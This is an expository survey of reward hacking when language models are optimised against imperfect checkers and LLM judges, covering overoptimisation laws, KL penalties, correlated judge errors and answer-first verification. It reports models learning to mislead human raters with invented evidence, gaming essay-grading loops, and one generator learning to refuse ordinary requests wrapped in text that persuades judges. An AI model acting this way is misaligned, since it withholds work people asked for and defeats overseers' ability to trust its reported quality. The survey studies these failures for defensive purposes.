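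Over a mixed set of problems, extra tries can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the problems are easier, with 20% of outputs right, and half are harder, with 5% right. After one try at each, about 58% of the accepted answers are right. After many tries, nearly every problem has an accepted answer, and the figure drops to about 52% because a larger share of those answers comes from the harder problems. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of tries was often below ten when wrong acceptances were penalised. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual marking of solutions. The gap between them persisted regardless of how many samples the models drew, and false positives were more common on harder problem sets.

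The share of accepted work that is right falls when the generator adapts to the checker. If the generator learns what passes and the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50%, as in the third row, the checker accepts 59 of every 100 outputs instead of 27, although still only 20 of the 100 are right. A developer watching the pass rate would see it more than double, while the share of accepted work that was right fell from 70% to 32%. Hegazy and colleagues caution about this risk. A false-acceptance rate measured on the generator's first drafts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on its tenth drafts.

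### The pressure from selection, revision and training

Selection puts the least pressure on the checker per output scored, because selection can return only what the original model would have written. Finding an output that the model writes once in a million tries therefore takes about a million samples.

Revision can make the checker's score diverge from quality faster, because the generator can use the checker's remarks as targets. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, metric gaming appeared within five rounds.

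Training carries what worked on one prompt over to all the others. Over thousands of verdicts, an output that was once very rare can become routine. In the distillation experiments, the frozen discriminator stayed reliable for only about 300 steps.

### Reward against distance from the starting model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this effect, though it used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models, the checker, and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

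They measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the original). It is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of samples. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

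- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces them. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the checker. The table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

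| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and each further sample lowers it on average. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers it only slightly here, because best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly.

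Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger checkers had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. More training data for the checker also helped, although checkers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

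These experiments measure the gap between two reward models, but not any gap between the larger one and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. These methods train no separate reward model, so overoptimisation can happen without one.

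### Choosing among answers at run time

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-n sampling. Suppose a checker is accurate except on the 5% of outputs that it scores highest. The chance that at least one sample falls in that 5% is 40% with 10 samples and 92% with 50. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring sample, so with 50 samples the user almost always gets an output from the range where the checker is wrong. Khalaf and colleagues built a checker with errors of this kind and found that, from around 50 samples on, a more cautious selection rule raised true quality by about 10% over best-of-n.

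They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem doesn't support their claim that reward hacking is "inevitable", because it allows quality to rise throughout. With at most one turning point, the best n is easy to find from a set of outputs with known true scores, but getting those scores again requires measuring quality outside the loop.

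Huang, Block and colleagues explain the rise and fall as two competing effects. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, their upper bound on the shortfall from ideal quality with N samples is

C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent answer, and the second rises because the checker has more chances to make a serious error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. Such a bound describes bad cases rather than typical ones, but accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems also rose and then fell as N increased, both in their experiments and in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

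Both papers propose more cautious selection rules. The paper by Huang, Block and colleagues accepts outputs at random, with a probability that depends on how far the score exceeds a cut-off, and limits how much more likely selection can make any output. Drawing more samples then doesn't make the rule favour high scores more strongly, and the method's guarantee holds however large N gets. Someone still has to choose how cautious the rule should be.

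### People as the checker

People can misjudge outputs too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on stand-ins for human judgement would also make models better at fooling people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained small models on programming problems and on questions about long passages. For the questions, the checker was a reward model trained on human judgements. For the programs, it was the two simplest tests for each problem, chosen to resemble the tests people tend to write.

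Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Correct verdicts earned them more money. The false-acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and checker | Change in human approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
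| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate than before, but they had become better at inventing convincing evidence, and their wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The imperfect checkers therefore seem to cause the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

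In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the set-up. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. They retrained a model against the general reward model with the full passages, a newer base model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of gaming. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the gaming did not return, so missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original gaming. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

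One version of the LessWrong forum post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long inputs is common, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. The human results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But a checker that never sees the passage can reward little except persuasiveness, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often well-run training has this effect.

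### Random errors

A checker's errors cancel out over many outputs when they have no pattern and something averages them. For example, averaging ten scores of the same essay reduces random noise, and in training, scattered errors push the weights in no consistent direction.

Selection does not average the errors, though. It picks the highest score, which usually includes a lucky one. Suppose true quality and the checker's error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 outputs will then score about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. Gao and colleagues give the general formula. Of any gain in the score, the expected share that is real is

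variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

In the example, this is one half. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises with the score, so random errors of this kind can't make quality fall.

Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and they attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors in the checker. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the checker's training data, so it learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Because these errors all favour the same kind of answer, training on more prompts only strengthens the generator's tendency to produce it. Averaging several checkers doesn't help either if they share the error, as language models often do.

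### Mild optimisation

A little optimisation is often safe because a reasonable checker's scores tend to track quality among the generator's ordinary outputs. Wang and colleagues note that high scores go with real quality early in training, but stop doing so once strong optimisation produces kinds of output that were rare in the checker's training data. In the acceptance arithmetic, if a checker accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, an accepted output is more likely to be right than an unchecked one.

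Most accepted outputs can still be wrong if the generator is rarely right. When only 5% of outputs are right, the checker in the second row of the acceptance table raises the share to 33% among those it accepts. A checker can also give worse outputs higher scores from the start, and then even mild optimisation lowers quality. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the best choice in that case is to ignore the checker.

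Also, without some outside measurement, a developer can only guess when optimisation stops being mild, because the checker's score can keep rising after true quality has peaked. Huang, Block and colleagues warn that the safe number of samples may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

Developers often limit optimisation by adding a penalty to the training objective. The generator then maximises

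expected score − λ × KL divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ). With λ = 1, an output that scores 2 points more than another becomes about 7 times more likely relative to it than before. With λ = 0.5, it becomes about 55 times more likely.

The penalty keeps the generator close to its original outputs, where the checker is more likely to be accurate. It works the same way whether or not a score is deserved, because the solution depends only on the score and the original probability. If two outputs start out equally likely and both score 9, they get the same boost even if one of them is bad. The penalty also limits real improvements that would take the generator far from its original behaviour.

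Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it, although they caution that other settings might give different results.

The amount of drift worth allowing depends on how much data trained the checker. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

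σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the checker's training data, σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and extra drift only adds risk. Aouad and colleagues trained checkers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. The highest true score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), as the theory predicts. M grows 500-fold over that range but log M only doubles, so a large increase in data justifies only a modest increase in drift.

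Rare but very large checker errors can make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the original model writes a certain output once in a million times, and the checker overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average score but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, so the penalty hardly discourages it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original. When errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty allows true quality to keep rising. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

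## When writer and judge make the same mistakes

A judge has usually learned from much the same text as the generator, and often the two are the same model. Suppose a shop sells a coat for £80 after a 20% discount, and a generator gives the original price as £96 because it added 20% back on. The right answer is £100, since £80 is 80% of £100. A judge prone to the same mistake will accept £96, while one with unrelated weaknesses will probably reject it. Shared mistakes do more harm in a loop than the same number of unrelated ones, because the generator already produces the wrong outputs that the judge overrates, so selection, revision and training need little search to reach them.

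### The essay loop, with and without its history

Pan and colleagues' college-essay experiment, in which one model both revised and graded the essays, was an early sign of this problem. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores for the original essays were close to the human raters' scores, and diverged from them only as the revisions went on. The 23 raters had a background in the humanities, and none graded two versions from the same run, so they couldn't give a version credit just for being an improvement.

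One run suggests what raised the judge's scores. The applicant's essay describes a school choral-speaking practice that almost nobody attended, and closes with a joke about the team's later success. The judge gave it 6 out of 10 for depth and asked for more reflection. In the first two rounds, the generator, GPT-3.5, mostly swapped words, changing heavy rain to "torrential rain", and then added two sentences after the joke spelling out the lesson about trust and leadership. The depth score rose to 9, although explaining the lesson after a closing joke arguably makes the ending worse. In the next round, the generator returned the essay almost unchanged, but the judge lowered the score for details from 9 to 7.

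Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each version without the earlier drafts and feedback, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade the essays reasonably well, and something about taking part in the loop inflated its scores. Shared history seems to be the main cause. In different runs, the generator and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both saw the same number of rounds, and more so when both saw three. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one model then saw more history than either did in the runs where both saw one round.

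GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores and the human scores both rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped rising after one round or fell towards the end.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the generator and judge fell for the same shortcuts because they were the same model. Their experiment can't confirm this, since they never paired two different models, and a judge with the same weights stayed accurate when it didn't see the generator's history. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a judge should not share that history.

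### Training a model on its own verdicts

A fresh context is no longer enough when the judge's verdicts are used for training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own verdicts about school maths. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 in a separate prompt that did not contain the correct answer, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. For the held-out check, a program compared the model's answers to 1,319 other problems with the known answers. Zhou also switched off the generator's reasoning mode to keep its accuracy low.

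Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers, and 21% were right. After training, it accepted 94%, and 20% were right.

Training made the generator's wrong answers more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, an unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the rise cannot be explained just by the judge becoming more lenient. The later answers were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average, which rules out length as the explanation. In a control run, Zhou rewarded the generator for matching the correct answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely moved, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO.

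A judge can become more lenient when training also changes how it grades. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to follow instructions and to check whether it had followed them. The checker drifted towards approving everything, and the share of instructions the model actually followed fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

The control run gained only 3 points, which suggests that Zhou's generator had little room to improve and that convincing errors were therefore an easier way to earn reward. When a model has more room to improve, its own verdicts can be useful at first. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the same kind of problems and the base version of a Qwen3 model of the same size, but let it write out full solutions. The reward was the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was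 correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with training on the correct answers.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. Stopping early would have given an excellent result, but a developer would have needed some correct answers to know when to stop.

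### How large the gap can get

The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy follows from three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the false-acceptance rate, and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes right answers at a rate of 1 − m and wrong ones at a rate of f, so

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

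The gap between pass rate and accuracy is the share of wrong answers times the false-acceptance rate, minus the share of right answers times the false-rejection rate. Before Zhou's training, 79.1% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of those and rejected about 3.6% of the right ones. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, which matches the pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209. Training raised the false-acceptance rate to about 0.9 and left accuracy and the false-rejection rate almost unchanged.

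A judge can't pass more than 100% of answers, so f can't exceed 1 and the gap can't exceed 1 − a. This ceiling follows from the definitions, so an experiment can't falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can measure how close training brings the gap to the ceiling.

| Model and task | Right before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, no reasoning | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
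| Qwen3-8B, school maths, no reasoning | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, modified school maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap is small where the generator is usually right, so the headline result applies less to capable models on easy tasks. But a judge can still be poor when the gap is small. In the third row, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was only 0.09 because there were few wrong answers. On a mixed set of problems, those few are likely to be answers to the hardest problems, where a developer most needs the judge.

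Switching off reasoning was a way to create errors, but the problem also appears with full reasoning on. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs this way for each of 120 coding problems and used the same model's verdicts to choose among them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

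Training on a model's own verdicts does not always go wrong. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-acceptance rate rose significantly.

### Other judges accept the same answers

Zhou had several judges from other developers grade the same answers. These judges should have caught the errors if Qwen3-4B had merely learned to exploit its own quirks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

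| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The other judges played no part in the training, yet each accepted more wrong answers afterwards. Even the panel, which rejected an answer if any one of its three members did, accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers across the three runs, and 55% in the lowest run. The training also created new errors of this kind. The panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and for 117 of those problems, none of its members had accepted the answer given before training.

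Zhou's explanation is that a judge that isn't given the correct answer grades answers by how plausible they look, and that similar answers look plausible to models from different developers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested plausibility more directly by giving 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varying only the explanation that came with the answer.

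The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when they saw an ordinary explanation supporting the answer. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so the explanations made the judges more lenient overall without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain explanations. An explanation taken from a different question made the judges much stricter, which suggests that the effect depends on support for the particular answer and not on extra text.

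Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On easy questions, which the judges themselves answered with 93% accuracy, the explanations still cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. In the main test, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them. On another set of images, Cai and colleagues found that Luna rejected fewer wrong answers when they came with explanations.

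### Why a panel doesn't fix it

A panel of judges is meant to catch wrong answers that would fool a single judge, but it catches fewer of them if all the judges respond to plausibility. Suppose half of a generator's wrong answers look convincing and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers (0.5³). Instead, all three accept about 73% of the convincing ones (0.9³) and almost none of the clumsy ones, or about 36% overall.

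If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73% of them. A majority vote would accept 97%. Zhou proves more generally that if each judge's chance of accepting an answer rises with its plausibility, so does the panel's, under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that only plausibility links the judges' verdicts. A panel could avoid this result by including a member that rejects wrong answers on other grounds, such as by working out the answer itself.

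Before training, the panel in Zhou's experiment accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Based on the rates at which its judges individually accepted wrong answers, it would have accepted 24% if their errors had been unrelated. After training, the panel accepted 55%, compared with an expected 47% if the errors had been unrelated. By then, the overlap between the judges' errors was a smaller part of the problem than the number of wrong answers each judge accepted on its own.

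When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the generator learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's false-acceptance rate on the smaller sample rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel of the generator and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward less noisy, but accuracy still collapsed with long training.

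### How many opinions a panel is worth

Statisticians have a standard way to discount opinions that overlap. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their combined verdict contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

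All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member's 71.8%, and on two other sets of items the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to overlapping errors. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagree. Picking the best member requires correct labels, which a developer who turns to a panel may not have.

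More capable judges make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of answer pairs, instead of 0.6%. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the overlap, since accurate judges would all appear to be wrong on the same mislabelled pairs.

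A low effective number means that the judges' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, which matters in a loop that ends when every judge accepts. The panel can still be accurate, and the majority vote of these three judges was right 93.3% of the time. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The small models were much less accurate than the leading ones, but they made different errors.

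### Self-preference and similar models

Many studies have reported that judges prefer their own answers, so using a different model as the judge seems an easy remedy. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of this preference depends on authorship. They took questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than a competitor and measured how strongly it still favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge had favoured its own answer because it wrote it, it should have supported the replacement less strongly.

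Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge had written neither answer. A model that can't solve a problem is evidently bad at telling which of two answers to it is better, whoever wrote them. The rest looks like real self-preference, and it was larger for some models. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points more than other models' wrong answers.

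Hiding the writer's name or replacing the judge with a similar model is therefore unlikely to help much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

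A judge from a different model family than the generator does better on average. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers the judge accepted were counted. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the judge came from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family. This may be because the strongest models already check their work as they write, so the remaining errors are ones they can't detect.

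Choosing a judge from a different developer than the writer may be less useful than it was. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer, but also when the models are individually accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

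### Answering before judging

Asking the judge to be more careful did little in Zhou's experiment. Told to solve the problem independently and reject the answer when in doubt, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a verdict as acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false-acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the generator's answer throughout. In the coat example, the judge would have to write "£100" first, so an answer of £96 would be rejected however convincing its working was.

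The 1.2% comes from a sample of 128 problems and amounts to about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the generator's answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

The method has a ceiling of its own. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer, so

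false-acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so its error rate should have been at most 7% if it was solving them independently. When it was instructed to recompute the answers, the rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so it can't have been working independently. The answer it was shown presumably influenced its working.

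The same check also worked as a training reward. When Zhou rewarded the generator only if the judge had separately reached the same answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the gaming, but the generator's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

However, the conditions were favourable. The same model was right 93% of the time as a judge and 21% of the time as a generator, because the generator had to answer without reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that graded a visible answer had 256, so part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than from answering first.

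In an ordinary loop, the generator and judge have similar abilities, and the ceiling is much higher. It depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong, which tend to be hard for both. If the judge fails on 60% of those, it can accept up to 60% of the generator's wrong answers, and it will come close to that ceiling if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. If both turn £80 into £96, for example, the judge will write down £96 and accept the generator's answer. Answering first stops the judge from being led by the generator's answer, but it can't correct a misconception they share.

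On the coding problems, the effect of making judges commit to a solution first depended on their ability. With 16 programs, the gap between the pass rate and the true rate fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Answering first had a smaller effect in a study by Cai and colleagues. They told ten of their judges to answer the question about the image before grading, and the rejection of wrong answers with misleading explanations rose by only 13% in relative terms, with large differences between judges. A judge told to answer first may still abandon its answer while grading, whereas Zhou's rule allowed acceptance only on a match. The method can also make a judge reject correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with no source to consult flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer,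 and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question apparently led the judge to form its own view of the answer and grade against that.

Judges can avoid that difficulty by checking claims against a trusted source, where one exists. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of a set of claims with altered numbers. When the same panel had a trusted reference to compare against, it unanimously accepted none of them.

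All of this requires an answer that the judge can write down in advance and compare. School maths problems and many factual questions have one, but a college essay does not, and Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

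## Stronger judges and detailed rubrics

When a generator games its judge on open-ended work such as essays or medical advice, the obvious remedies are a better judge or more explicit criteria. Both usually make judging more accurate on a fixed set of outputs. The harder test is to train a generator against the improved judge and see whether quality rises with the score.

### Judges that reason before scoring

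*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that give only a score. The standard was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored answers to many kinds of request from 0 to 9. The judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained on about 164,000 examples to give the same scores, and the reasoning judges also learned from the standard's written reasoning. Three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the standard scored their answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

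Most generators trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the top score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from the standard peaked and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from the standard kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This rise was not good evidence that the remedy had worked. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the generators, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround each refusal with text that led judges to rate refusing as the correct response. The standard gave a high score to a refusal to write an essay,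 for example.

Rewriting the standard's instructions to target this pattern did not help. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter generator won about 90% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It won only 39% in the benchmark's other section, where a generator trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers won 86%. The two generators that started from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

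The reasoning judges had learned their reasoning from the standard, so they presumably shared its blind spots, and outputs that exploited those blind spots scored well with both. The standard was therefore a poor held-out check, even though only the judges had scored the generators during training. The problem was discovered only because people read the outputs.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

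Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each judge agreed with the standard on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. These scores predicted almost nothing about what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Generators' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
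| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the standard's scores | 86.0 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, also taught the standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also taught the standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the standard almost equally well but led to opposite results. The second row tests a stronger judge and detailed rubrics together. The standard wrote a separate rubric for each request, which gave this judge the highest agreement in the table, but the generators still gamed the judge.

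A fixed test set contains answers that other models wrote before training began, so a judge's results on it are weak evidence of how the judge will score the unfamiliar answers that training produces.

A judge can also agree with the test labels for bad reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three standard tests differed by less than one percentage point. They trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter generator against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The generator trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of science, coding and other skills, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

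On one of the tests, 59% of the judge RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the judge Qwen3-14B. In one example of this error, a judge compares two replies to someone whose presentation went terribly. It correctly prefers the consoling reply to the clinical one, but only because the consoling reply uses bullet points. A generator trained on such verdicts can be rewarded for using bullet points even if it offers no sympathy.

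Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, seem to contradict Liu and colleagues on the value of reasoning. They trained judges of five sizes to imitate a 32-billion-parameter reference model, which had learned to rate creative writing from Reddit votes on stories. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference model more often than those that did not. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges without reasoning produced the better generator, as rated by the reference model. In one experiment, a half-trained reasoning judge also produced a better generator than the fully trained version, which was more accurate.

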